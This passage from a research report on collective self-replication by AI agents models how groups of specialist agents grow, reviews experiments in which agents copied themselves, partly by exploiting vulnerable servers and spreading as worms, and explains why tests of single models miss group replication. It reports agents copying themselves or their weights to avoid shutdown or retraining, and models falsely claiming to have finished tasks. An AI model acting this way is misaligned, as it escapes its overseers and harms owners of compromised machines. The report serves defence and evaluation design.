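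The opposite error is more worrying. Adding one money agent to the original 16 might complete the set of roles and raise the success rate from zero to well above break-even. A smooth curve through groups of one, four and 16 agents would not show this jump. For specialists, success depends on how many agents fill each role and whether new groups keep the roles in workable proportions.

### Two types that need each other

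A simple calculation shows how two declining types can grow together. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that, after each period, every compute agent leaves an average of 0.2 compute agents and 1.0 money agents, and that every money agent leaves 0.2 money agents and 1.0 compute agents. If $x$ and $y$ are the numbers of compute and money agents, then

$$\begin{pmatrix}x_{t+1}\\y_{t+1}\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&1.0\\1.0&0.2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x_t\\y_t\end{pmatrix}$$

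If the group starts with 100 of each type, it has $20+100=120$ of each in the next period, so the population grows by a factor of 1.2. If a defender removes every money agent, including any that the compute agents produce, the 100 compute agents fall to 20 after one period and 4 after two. Money agents decline in the same way without compute agents.

Cadotte gives a similar example in which each agent produces 0.75 agents of its own kind and 0.5 of the other, so the population grows by a factor of 1.25. He warns that "alone" needs careful definition in such a model. If an evaluator starts with 100 compute agents and no money agents, the next period contains 20 compute agents and 100 money agents, so the total has already grown to 120. To test one type alone, the evaluator has to keep removing the other.

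This is a serious limitation for modelling collective replication, because a compute agent with no money should not be able to start a money agent in the first place. Cadotte's second model avoids the problem. Each type produces only its own kind, but reproduces faster when the other is more abundant. One type might supply credentials, for example, while the other supplies computing capacity. If $U_1$ and $U_2$ are their abundances, the first type follows

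$$U_{1,t+1}=\left[0.75+0.75\,\frac{U_{2,t}}{1+U_{2,t}}\right]U_{1,t}$$

and the second follows the same equation with the labels exchanged. Abundance is on a relative scale, where 1 is the level of a partner that provides half the maximum benefit.

Without its partner, either type loses a quarter of its numbers each generation and has almost disappeared after 15. When both start at 1, their combined abundance rises from 2 to about 4.5 after five generations, 19 after ten and 128 after 15. But each grows only while the other's abundance is above 0.5. If both start at 0.25 or below, both die out. The first model has no such threshold, so any starting population grows, however small.

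Biologists have studied this kind of dependence for decades. *Ecological theory of mutualism* (Hale and Valdovinos, 2021) reviews models of two species that benefit each other, such as plants and their pollinators. When at least one species cannot persist without the other, nearly all the models with stable coexistence at high numbers also have a threshold at low numbers. If one partner becomes too rare, an abundant partner that depends on it can go extinct, because the rare one cannot recover in time to support it.

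The partners also have to help each other enough. In the simplest models, where benefits grow in proportion to the partner's numbers, two species that depend on each other have a threshold only if those benefits are strong. If the benefits are weak, both species always die out. *Correction to Ecological theory of mutualism* (2024) corrects a caption in the original review that swapped these two cases. More realistic models limit the benefits, so populations above the threshold settle at a stable size instead of growing forever.

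The review implies that rescuing an abundant species may require conservationists to add more of its rare partner. A defender against replicating agents would want to do the reverse and remove the agents in the rare role, even if hundreds in other roles keep running. This works less well if the group has substitutes for that role. Hale and Valdovinos point out that most species have several potential partners, so losing one need not be fatal. A group of agents with several independent sources of income would be similarly robust.

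The matrix approach extends to any number of types. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses a matrix to model how unsafe behaviour might spread between agents running on different models. Each entry is the expected number of agents of one type that a single affected agent of another type would lead into the same behaviour. An outbreak can become large if the matrix's overall growth factor exceeds 1. In this model, existing agents change their behaviour and no new agents are created. Wu and colleagues did not measure how often agents interact or how quickly they recover, so their model, too, cannot yet show whether a real system is above the threshold.

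### The scarcest role sets the pace

A different calculation counts complete groups instead of individual agents. These numbers are also invented for illustration. Suppose that in each period every group obtains enough compute for three new groups, enough money for two and enough working models for 1.5. A new group needs all three, so working models are the bottleneck and each group produces 1.5 new ones on average. If 60% of existing groups disappear in the same period, the number of groups multiplies by

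$$1-0.6+\min(3,\,2,\,1.5)=1.9$$

If a defender removes the money agent from every group, production drops to zero and the multiplier falls to $1-0.6+0=0.4$. The true multiplier is probably lower, since groups without money may also fail to pay for the servers they already use.

More compute would not help these groups grow. Doubling the supply of working models would, but it would raise the multiplier only to 2.4, where money would become the bottleneck. Defenders could stop the population growing by reducing any one role's supply to 0.6 of a new group per period or less. That would take a cut of 60% for working models, 70% for money or 80% for compute. The smallest cut is in the scarcest role, although it may not be the easiest to make.

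Trade between groups can make a shrinking population grow. Suppose working models are plentiful, half of the groups each obtain enough compute for three new groups but no money, and the other half each obtain enough money for three but no compute. No group can replicate alone, so with the same 60% losses, the population shrinks by more than half in each period. If the groups pool their resources, they have enough for 1.5 new groups per existing group, and the population almost doubles in each period instead. An evaluator who tested each group alone would see it produce no new groups, whether or not the groups could trade.

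## Experiments in which AI agents copied themselves

AI agents have copied themselves in laboratory experiments since at least March 2025. At first, researchers gave the agent a machine to copy itself to. By 2026, agents had to break into a machine first, and some of their copies made further copies. In every experiment, though, the researchers supplied something that an agent outside a laboratory would have to get on its own, such as a poorly defended target, a model running on a separate machine or the money for hardware.

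Most of the experiments tested whether one agent could carry out every step of replication alone. They are relevant to collective replication mainly because they show which roles a capable agent would still need a partner for. In two of the 2026 studies, machines also split the work, which is closer to replication by a group.

### Testing the steps separately

The UK government's AI Security Institute published the benchmark *RepliBench* in April 2025. It divides replication into four abilities: obtaining model weights, installing copies on new machines, acquiring money or compute, and keeping those machines out of human control. It has 20 families of tasks, but the institute's announcement gives the number of individual tasks as 65 in one place and 86 in another. In one family, an agent signs up for a simulated cloud account. In another, it has to set up a copy elsewhere on a network, and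 the copy has to do the same, so that family applies the second-generation criterion.

The institute tested seven models. The best, which Air and colleagues identify as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 task families, and in nine when the institute used only the hardest versions. A score is the chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This measure suits an agent that can fail unnoticed and try again, but it overstates the chances of an agent whose first failure would alert somebody.

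The models did well where a website or program had a clear interface. They could navigate cloud providers' sites, choose machines of the right size and handle cryptocurrency. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. But none passed the simulated identity check, and they struggled to set up lasting deployments from scratch or to get model weights past realistic security. An agent with these results could fill the compute role in a group but would be a poor choice for keeping the group running. Teaming the models up would not have solved the identity problem, because they all failed the check, but a human helper could have solved it.

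These scores are now old. The institute expected better image generation to improve results on the identity check, and Air and colleagues cite a later report in which the institute's measure of self-replication ability rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Even the original scores may have been too low. Some models reported finishing tasks they had not started, skipped parts that seemed ethically dubious, or refused after noticing that the environment was simulated. The institute treated failure on the tasks as evidence that a model probably couldn't replicate, but did not claim that passing them all meant a model could.

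### Copying onto a machine the agent may use

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested the whole process at once, a month before RepliBench appeared. They built 32 agents from open models with between 1.7 billion and 123 billion weights, and told each to start a copy of itself in a second container, an isolated environment that behaves like a separate machine. Each agent received login details for a service that would create the container. It then had to transfer its own files, find and install missing software, and start both the model and the scaffold.

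Each agent had ten attempts, and 11 of the 32 agents succeeded at least once. The two best, which ran on Mistral Large and Qwen2.5-32B, each succeeded in seven. An agent whose model has about 14 billion weights, small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded in three. Agents with more capable models tended to succeed more often, with a correlation of 0.69 between an agent's success rate and its model's score on LiveBench, a broad test of language models. No agent whose model scored below 39 succeeded.

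OpenAI and Google DeepMind had recently found little replication ability in models that ranked well above the ones tested here. Pan and colleagues concluded that those companies had not drawn out everything their models could do. They may be partly right, since the scaffold greatly affects results, but the tasks also differed. OpenAI's evaluation included setting up a Bitcoin wallet and Google DeepMind's involved a real cloud platform, while the agents here logged in to a simple local service with details from their instructions.

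The other conditions were also favorable. The new container came with a suitable processor, nobody charged for it, and nobody tried to stop the transfer. The remaining work was mostly copying files, installing packages and reading error messages, which are routine for a system administrator. The result is still meaningful because these tasks make up almost all of the set-up role.

It is less clear whether the copies could have copied themselves. A run counted as a success when both programs were running in the new container and the copy answered a greeting. Pan and colleagues argue that an identical system has the same potential to replicate. This is a reasonable argument about skill, but the original agent got its login details from the researchers' instructions, and a copy would need someone to give it login details for another machine.

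### Copying onto a machine the agent must break into

In May 2026, Air and colleagues removed the largest of these simplifications by requiring the agent itself to gain control of the target. The table shows how often each model produced a working copy on the first target. The Qwen models, open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, copied their own weights, while the Claude and GPT models copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B.

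| Model | Working copies, excluding refusals | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0 of 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 4 of 31 (13%) | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 (81%) | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 | 0% |
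| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |

The published rates leave out runs in which the model refused. This is the right choice for measuring capability, but it removes more than half the runs for GPT-5.4 (46 of 82) and Qwen3.5-122B (77 of 124). Refusals also depended heavily on how the researchers worded the request, so they are a weak barrier against someone who wants the agent to comply.

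Models improved greatly within each family. Anthropic's went from 6% to 81% in nine months, more from better copying than from better break-ins. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 runs but copied the weights onto it in only eight. Claude Opus 4.6 copied them in all 35 runs in which it gained control.

The table's results for open and closed models aren't directly comparable, because the agents worked differently. A Claude or GPT agent did everything in one session, while the Qwen agents handed the copying to a second agent, and some runs failed because of this division. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target in 30 runs, but launched the second agent in only half of them. In three of those 15, the second agent never found the model's files. Qwen3.6-27B managed the handover in 27 of 28 cases, but 11 of the 27 transferred models failed to start. So a group whose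 members have the skills to replicate may still fail because one of them doesn't pass the work on properly. The handover here was about the simplest possible, since both agents ran on the same model and one gave the other its instructions.

To test whether copies could make copies, the researchers saved the state of a successful copy and started the next round from it, with a different weakness in the next target. Excluding refusals, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 10 of 114 second-round runs and 6 of 94 third-round runs. The drop from 19% in the first round to 9% and then 6% doesn't prove that copies deteriorate, because the targets also changed.

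An agent with a 9% success rate would need about 11 attempts on average to produce one copy, if its attempts were independent. Air and colleagues put replication time at 30 to 60 minutes, so 11 attempts might take six to eleven hours. Whether a population of such agents grows therefore depends less on the success rate per attempt than on how long each agent can keep trying before somebody shuts it down.

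In the clearest demonstration, which used ordinary rented machines, the researchers started Qwen3.6-27B once on a server in Canada with a single set of instructions. It copied itself to a machine in the United States. That copy made another in Finland, which made another in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and no person intervened until the researchers stopped it. This meets the second-generation criterion and is strong evidence that a single agent running on an open model can replicate under suitable conditions.

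Those conditions were still very favourable. The instructions named the target. Each target had one easily exploited weakness and no firewall, intrusion detection or other defences. It stored login details where real applications rarely keep them, and it had the right kind of processor and enough storage for the weights. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would probably be finding servers that are both vulnerable and powerful enough, but they did not test this.

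### Copies that rely on other machines

A worm is a malicious program that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes one whose copies share language models. A copy that lands on a machine with a powerful graphics processor runs its own model. A copy on a weaker machine sends its questions to one of those models and carries out the answers. This lets the worm spread to machines that cannot run a capable language model, which include most computers.

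The researchers released the worm 15 times into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines and let it run for seven days each time. It spread to 20.4 machines on average. The longest line of descent in each run averaged about five generations and reached seven at most, so copies routinely made further copies. The worm used an open model from 2025 that fits on a single processor, and the researchers had not trained the model further.

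Only about 37% of attempts went all the way from finding a weakness to starting a working copy. The worm made up for this by having many copies that could return to a difficult machine and try something else. If attempts were independent, three of them would have about a 75% chance of at least one success, and a week of attempts would capture almost every machine. The worm nevertheless failed to spread to more than a third of the machines, which suggests that some of them could withstand every approach it could devise, in which case extra copies would not have helped.

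The copies also coordinated by reserving targets, so that no two worked on the same one, and by pooling what they had learned about the network. They all relied on the same model, so they weren't specialized by skill, but they differed in what their machines allowed them to do. A copy on a weak device could extend the worm's reach but could not reason without help, so it could produce another copy only as part of a group.

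Guan and colleagues overstate the worm's resilience when they conclude that disabling any subset of the captured machines would not stop it. They reason that the remaining copies would carry on and share the load, but if defenders removed every machine that ran the model, the copies on weaker devices would have nothing to direct them, however many there were. The worm has no single point of failure, but it depends on machines powerful enough to run the model, and in a network with few of these, defenders might be able to remove them all quite easily.

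The network was also easier to attack than a real one. The researchers gave every machine at least one exploitable weakness and installed no active defenses. They also wrote tools that did much of the routine work of transferring and starting copies. At the start of each run, the worm used models on machines outside the network, which stood in for computers it had captured earlier. So the experiment shows how a worm of this kind can spread once it has somewhere to run its model, but doesn't fully test how it gets started.

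Four months later, Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, reported a related experiment at Anthropic. They set up eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices and planted a worm on one of them to find the others, copy itself to them and get a language model running on each. GLM-5.2, a large open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, directed the worm to all eight machines in four of five trials. In the remaining trial, the worm reached seven, according to 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. The smaller open models could do individual steps but made mistakes when combining them.

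The study soon drew criticism, most prominently from Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system and head of the software company CIQ. According to Nolan's *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (2026), he objected that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents had instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no login. In his view, the researchers had "engineered" the experiment to succeed, and it still did not demonstrate what the headline claimed. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) adds the objection that the controlling model ran elsewhere.

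The objection about logins is correct but limited. Zhou and Freeman called their evaluations simplified, and Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) noted that they had removed some security steps, so their experiment provides no evidence that GLM-5.2 can get into a protected device. But the agents that Air and colleagues and Guan and colleagues tested did have to break into machines, though only ones with deliberate weaknesses. The objection about instructions would count against a claim that AI agents want to spread, but a criminal who released a worm would instruct it to spread.

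A more serious problem for the headline is that GLM-5.2, which made the decisions, ran on a separate host and never copied its own weights. It instead installed Llama 3.1-8B, a much smaller model from Meta, on the eight machines. Switching off GLM-5.2's host would have stopped the whole worm at once. Under the definition in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which requires an agent to copy its weights, this was not self-replication.

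However, the arrangement that makes the study weaker evidence about a single agent also makes it more relevant to groups. One machine did the reasoning, while the others provided places to run and routes to further devices. A replicating group could divide the work in the same way, with one agent keeping a large model running on a rented or stolen server and others spreading across devices that couldn't hold it. The researchers provided the host themselves, so the experiment tested only the other steps, not whether agents could obtain a host, pay for it and replace it after a shutdown.

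### Small models on cheap devices

A worm would not need a separate host if the devices it captured could run a capable enough model. Zhou and Freeman tested whether this was physically possible by splitting a 26-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes. Each box cost about $55 and had 4 gigabytes of memory, far too little for the whole model. Each one therefore held a few layers and passed its results to the next. The boxes ran the model, but produced only 0.39 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second. At that speed, a 1,000-token plan takes about 43 minutes to write.

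The researchers set up the boxes themselves, so this experiment shows that the hardware is sufficient but doesn't show that an agent could organise it. 量子位 reports the researchers' estimate that a botnet, or network of captured devices, with two million members could run about 133,000 copies, with a combined output matching only that of around 40 data-centre processors. The copies would be hard to remove because there is no central machine to switch off, but they would have less computing power than many small companies can rent.

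Getting a model to run on an unfamiliar device is hard because each type of device has its own software and errors. In another test, Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, got Llama 3.1-8B running on eight of nine types of hardware, which ranged from a small hobbyist computer to a powerful gaming processor. Again, it installed a different model rather than itself.

When an agent failed or got stuck, the researchers started a new one and gave it the previous agent's records of what had gone wrong. With these records, the success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to between 61% and 84% in later ones, without any change to the weights. This weakens the assumption that copies are only ever as good as the original, because a population can improve at the set-up role just by passing on text.

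The researchers also gave the small model a much stronger adviser, Claude Opus 4.8. According to 量子位, this did not help, because the small model didn't understand its problems well enough to ask useful questions. A team of specialists may likewise be unable to use a skill that one member has if the agent doing the work can't tell what help it needs.

The study's forecast depends on two conditions, which 爱范儿's *AI学会“寄生繁殖”了，Anthropic用15台破电视盒子养活大模型* (2026) explains. A model has to be small enough to fit on cheap devices and capable enough to complete the whole chain. Fitting on cheap devices means having roughly 30 billion weights or fewer, even when several devices share the model. In October 2026, no tested model met both conditions. Zhou and Freeman extrapolated the past improvement of small models, 13.7 points a year on a general capability index, and predicted that these models would match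 GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

The trend may well continue, but the forecast assumes that equal scores on a general index mean equal ability to replicate. Five trials of one model are also weak evidence for where the threshold lies. Other experiments suggest that it depends as much on the hardware and scaffold as on the model. The 27-billion-weight Qwen model that copied itself across three continents was already below the size limit, but it ran on data-centre processors with standard software. Guan and colleagues compensated for their small model's weaknesses with an elaborate scaffold that controlled what information the model received at each step. Small models could therefore replicate on well-equipped servers months before the forecast, but they had not yet copied themselves across a collection of TV boxes.

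### Replicating without an instruction

In all of the main tests above, the agent was told to replicate. A few experiments have examined whether agents will do so without being told. *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, gave agents control of a Kubernetes cluster, a system that runs programs across many machines. Its main result, as Air and colleagues summarise it, is that over half of the models tried to replicate under operational pressure. But starting extra copies of a program is a normal function of such a cluster, so the result is better evidence about whether agents create copies they shouldn't than about whether they could get onto machines that nobody had given them.

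Pan and colleagues also built a scenario in which an agent working on an unrelated task discovers that people intend to shut it down. They reported that the agent sometimes copied itself elsewhere so that it could continue. In other tests that Air and colleagues review, models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server after learning that they would be replaced. In one study, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents describing plans to retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then tried to copy its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, versus 0.5% in the comparison condition.

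These results show that the right situation can produce the behaviour, but they don't show that such situations are common. The AI Security Institute reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations up to 2025, even as capability rose. None of these studies looked at whether several agents would agree to replicate together. That is a different question, because each agent in a group might see only a request to rent a server or move a file, and have no reason to refuse.

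### What a single agent still cannot do

Agents that run on open weights can replicate alone, at least on suitable and poorly defended servers. No closed model in these experiments obtained its own weights, but they lacked access rather than skill. Claude Opus 4.6 set up another model's weights in 81% of the runs it didn't refuse, so it might only have needed a partner with permission to read Opus's weights. A closed model with strong technical skills and restricted access is therefore a more realistic candidate for collective replication than a group of weak models that can each do one thing.

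The experiments provide much less evidence about defences. None of the networks had people or software actively hunting for the agents, so nobody knows how far the success rates would fall against a competent defender. Air and colleagues point out that replication leaves visible traces, since it involves copying the model's files, about 119 gigabytes for the largest Qwen model, and starting a new model server on the target. However, both are routine on machines that companies use for AI work. Air and colleagues also note that a replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, while organisations take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. A worm on home devices would move less data but might stand out more, because a TV box seldom needs to send several gigabytes to other devices nearby.

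The evidence is weakest for the role of obtaining money. The agents that copied themselves end to end either received their machines from the researchers or took them over, and none had to earn an income. RepliBench tested some financial tasks, but only in simulation and separately from the other tasks. The sums involved are modest. Air and colleagues put the rent for the hardware that runs Qwen3.6-27B at $1 to $2 an hour, or $720 to $1,440 for a 30-day month. Their largest Qwen model would cost $3,600 to $5,760 for the same period. Money, and any partner with an income, would matter more if better server security made compute harder to steal.

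## What a test of one model cannot show about a group

A model that cannot do a step required for replication cannot replicate in isolation, but it may still replicate if another agent, a company or a person can do that step. Developers often treat a failed test of such a step as evidence of safety. This inability argument is sound for a single isolated model, but not for one that has such help.

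### The argument for a single model

The AI Security Institute built RepliBench partly to support such arguments: "if models can't perform all these tasks, they likely can't autonomously replicate". To choose the tasks, the institute adapted fault tree analysis, an engineering method that starts from an unwanted event and works backwards to everything that has to happen first. Most of the tasks are component tests, which each cover one step, such as renting a server. An end-to-end test would instead cover all the steps in sequence, from one running agent to a new one.

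Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, define inability as a system being incapable of something "even absent any safeguards". They distinguish it from control, where safeguards stop the system, and from trustworthiness, where the system could cause harm but reliably doesn't. They focus on inability because it is the simplest and best understood of these arguments, and note that developers in 2024 mostly relied on it.

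The logic is simple. If replication needs several steps and $p_i$ is the chance that a model completes step $i$, then

$$P(\text{replication}) \le \min_i p_i$$

A model that obtains money in 1% of its attempts cannot replicate in more than 1% of them, however well it does everything else. This is true even if failures at different steps are linked. A tester can therefore show that a model rarely replicates by finding one necessary step that it rarely completes, without running the whole chain.

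Even for one model, the argument depends on how good the tests are. *Safety Cases* (2024) lists several conditions. The testers have to be about as good at devising harmful strategies as users and the AI systems are. Failing the test tasks has to mean the model would fail in reality. The model also has to keep failing after training on those tasks, and as it changes during deployment.

### Who has to be unable

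In the formal logic of *A Logic of Inability* (2026), each claim of inability names a particular coalition, or set of agents, that cannot guarantee some outcome. Two agents that cannot guarantee an outcome separately might still be able to guarantee it together. This is why checking components one by one cannot guarantee that the whole system is safe, as *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves. An outcome that a coalition cannot guarantee may also still happen under some combination of all the agents' actions.

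If a group gives each step to its best member, and $p_{ij}$ is the chance that agent $j$ completes step $i$, the limit becomes

$$P(\text{replication}) \le \min_i \max_j p_{ij}$$

One agent's low score does not show that the group cannot replicate. To argue that the group is unable to, a developer has to find a step at which every member is weak.

The helper can also be a company or a person. A hosting company that offers ready-to-use open models can do much of the set-up work, so an agent that cannot install a model may only need money. A person can do a step that the agent cannot, such as passing an identity check.

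The corresponding argument in cybersecurity considers an AI system working with a human. Goemans and colleagues ask whether the system would let a technical non-expert work as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice, so the human attacker can contribute whatever the system lacks. A replication test that runs one model alone has no such partner. Their cybersecurity template does include the claim that individually acceptable risks remain acceptable together, but this refers to different risks from one system, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and doesn't cover combinations of systems.

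A gap in an inability argument matters less if the developer has other protections. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reviewed one safety case and found that many objections would have defeated an inability argument on its own, but were less serious because the case also relied on control. However, control has a similar gap for group replication, because a developer's safeguards cover its own models and servers but not a partner that runs on open weights elsewhere.

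### Two agents that fail separately

The invented scores below show how large the difference can be. Agent A is good at getting weights and compute, while agent B is good at getting money and training models.

| Step | Agent A | Agent B | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting weights | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Getting compute | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Getting money | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Training or setting up | 10% | 90% | 90% |
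| Whole chain | 0.81% | 0.81% | 65.6% |

If the steps succeed or fail independently, either agent alone completes the chain with probability $0.9^2\times0.1^2=0.0081$. Together they complete it with probability $0.9^4\approx0.656$, 81 times as often. A developer who tested each agent separately would see it fail more than 99 times in 100, on average.

The agents also have to pass work to each other. If this takes three handovers and each succeeds 90% of the time, the pair's success rate falls to $0.9^7$, or about 48%. The pair would do better than one agent as long as each handover succeeded more than about 23% of the time. Some handovers in Air and colleagues' experiments were much less reliable than 90%, but even if each succeeded only 50% of the time, the pair would succeed about 8% of the time, ten times as often as either agent alone.

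Real failures may not be independent, because one security alert could block several steps. Even then, an agent with these scores can succeed alone at most 10% of the time. If the handovers always work, the pair succeeds at least 60% of the time, because the chance that any of four steps fails is at most 40% when each fails 10% of the time.

A 10% success rate alone doesn't show why an agent fails, and the reason affects how much a partner would help. If the failures are bad luck and the agent can try each step up to ten times, it has about a 65% chance of completing a step that it usually fails, and about a 42% chance of completing the whole chain without a partner. If it fails because it has no bank account, trying again won't help. A partner is therefore most valuable when an agent lacks a skill or permission.

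The example also assumes that agents give each other honest and complete information. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of four agents chose between two options, such as job candidates, after each agent received some facts that the others lacked. A single agent given all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running on the other models 17% to 36% of the time. Passing on a payment or a password is simpler than persuading a group to change its mind, so 90% may be reasonable for routine handovers but is probably too high for those that require judgement.

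### Six blind spots

Tests of single models can miss such a pair for six separate reasons, and correcting one leaves the others in place.

Developers report scores for each model separately. According to *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), most model cards (the documents that accompany new models), leaderboards and benchmarks measure individual models. Each developer is responsible for its own products, so nobody has the job of combining its results with a competitor's. Pooling the scores is easy, since an analyst only has to take the best one at each step. But if every model fails the same step, as with RepliBench's identity check, the pooled result fails there too.

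Most tests also give the agent no partner to trade with, because they are designed to measure what a model can do alone. An agent with spare computing power but no money can't sell that computing power to anyone, so the test records only that the agent couldn't get money. Researchers have largely studied teams and replication separately. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 40 benchmarks in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*. Nine focused on multi-agent risks such as collusion, fraud and leaks of private information, and six, including RepliBench, focused on autonomy and control.

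Developers' own safety reports have the same gap. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026) found only two examples of multi-agent evaluations in them: some basic tests of Claude Opus 5, and Vending Bench Arena, in which agents compete in business. Testing a model with a single partner would help, but the result might not apply to other partners. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) found that agents' ability to persuade, deceive and coerce each other varies with the pairing. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates* reports that models with nearly the same general capability can differ by up to 11 points as teammates.

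Tests of groups usually keep them small, largely because of cost. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, explain that the number of possible states grows combinatorially with the number of agents. Testers also have to repeat each run, because the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. A developer who finds that a group of 16 cannot sustain itself may learn little about a group of 500, because the larger group could be above the critical population. Larger tests are possible, and Crawley and Tanaka cite an experiment on software tasks with up to 1,024 agents. They also note that existing security tests of agent networks, including one with over a hundred agents, keep the population fixed. Such tests cannot show whether it would grow.

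A capability test also misses differences in access, because it normally gives every model the same tools. A company may let one copy of a model read its source code and another make payments, and capability scores don't reflect this difference. Li and colleagues found that 26 of the 40 benchmarks gave agents only limited tools, which makes it hard to tell whether an agent is safe or lacked the means to do harm. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) warns that as agents grow more autonomous, it becomes harder to argue that missing access makes them safe, because they may obtain the access themselves. In a group, an agent may not need to obtain access if another member already has it.

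Testers also leave most fine-tuned variants of a model untested. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a model to particular work, and other people can do it after the developer's tests. Specialization widens this gap because a variant in a group has to be good at only one step, and can even get worse at the others, while a variant replicating alone has to be good enough at all of them. A tester who fine-tunes one model for the whole chain may therefore underestimate what four variants could do together if each had learned a different role.

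Finally, many tests count the first copy as a success, presumably because testing the copy as well takes more time and money. This can exaggerate the danger if the copy lacks an account that it needs for the next round of copying. It can also understate it. If agent A sets up a new copy of agent B, a test of whether A can copy itself counts this as a failure, even though the group now has one of the members it needs for a successor group.

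### If one model can fill every role

These blind spots matter much less if a single model can do every step. A model that scores 90% on each of the four steps completes the chain 65.6% of the time without handovers, compared with 48% for the pair. It can also start subagents, which work under its direction, when dividing the work helps. A well-run test of that model might therefore cover any team it could form.

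*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) gives a formal version of this objection. It proves that when every agent in a team runs on the same model, one agent can play each part in turn and produce the same sequence of messages and actions with the same probabilities. The proof has three conditions:

- The tools always have the same effects when given the same inputs.
- The choice of which agent acts next depends only on the visible history and the tools' results.
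- The model's outputs involve no randomness, or the team and the single agent share the same random choices.

At each step, the single agent receives the same instructions and history that the team member would have received, so it has the same chance of producing each possible output.

The experiments in that study mostly agreed with the proof. With the small model GPT-4o mini in every role, a single agent scored between 3.7 points below and 1 point above the corresponding team on six benchmarks of coding, mathematics and reading, and usually cost less. Anthropic's work on finding software vulnerabilities is consistent with this. A group of 45 coordinating agents found 266 vulnerabilities, compared with 21 for agents working separately, but the group used about four times as many tokens and searched more of the code. In the parts of the code that both searched, the two approaches used a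 similar number of tokens per vulnerability.

However, the proof assumes that the single agent has every tool that any team member has, which may not be true outside a laboratory. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had no access to its own weights, and playing an administrator would not give it an administrator's password.

The proof also doesn't cover teams of different models. The researchers tried one combination, GPT-4o mini with Claude 3.5 Haiku, and it never beat the best single-model arrangement by more than 0.4 points. This is weak evidence about replication, because both models could attempt all the tasks and the automatically designed team was not necessarily the best possible. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) found that combining models that were each judged safe enabled misuse.

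A larger budget can change the result even when skills and access are the same. Agent A in the example has about an 8% chance of completing the chain at least once in ten independent attempts, but a 56% chance in 100. A group can make many more attempts than a short test allows. The tester could run more attempts, but would need to know roughly how many a real group could make.

Scale is harder to reproduce with one agent, because the proof concerns what a team does, not how long it takes. A single agent working at the same speed would need about 27 years to do what 10,000 agents do in a day, giving defenders plenty of time to respond. Anderson accepts that tests of one agent might in theory elicit the same worrying behaviour, but argues that they cannot show how a larger swarm would develop or what it could do.

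Testing a single agent is enough if the group would run on one model and the test gives the agent everything the group would have, including all the members' tools and permissions, the ability to start subagents, and enough tokens and time. If the agent still fails, a group of its copies would probably fail too. Testing a single agent is also enough if it passes, since it needs no partner to replicate. Group tests are therefore most informative for models that fail some of the steps, and for models that have the skills to replicate but not the access.

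## Experiments on how well teams of agents work together

A team of AI agents tends to outperform a single agent when it can use more total resources, or when the work splits into independent parts. With the same total resources, it often does worse. Depending on their goals and setting, team members may cooperate, sabotage one another, or skip checks that any of them would have made alone.

None of these experiments gave a group the task of replicating. Most also used the same model and similar tools for every agent, so they measure how well agents share work that each could attempt alone. They provide much less evidence about specialists that fill gaps in one another's abilities.

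### Four agents with a larger budget

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the announcement of a new model family, compares one agent running GPT-5.6 Sol with a team of four. According to OpenAI's guide for developers, a primary agent divides up the task, the others work on their parts in parallel, and the primary agent combines the results. The agents therefore have different assignments but the same skills. The comparison did not control for token use, and the team used more tokens than the single agent.

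| Benchmark | Type of task | One agent | Four agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | Difficult web searches | 90.4% | 92.2% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | Exploits for known vulnerabilities | 71.2% | 74.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line work | 88.8% | 91.9% |

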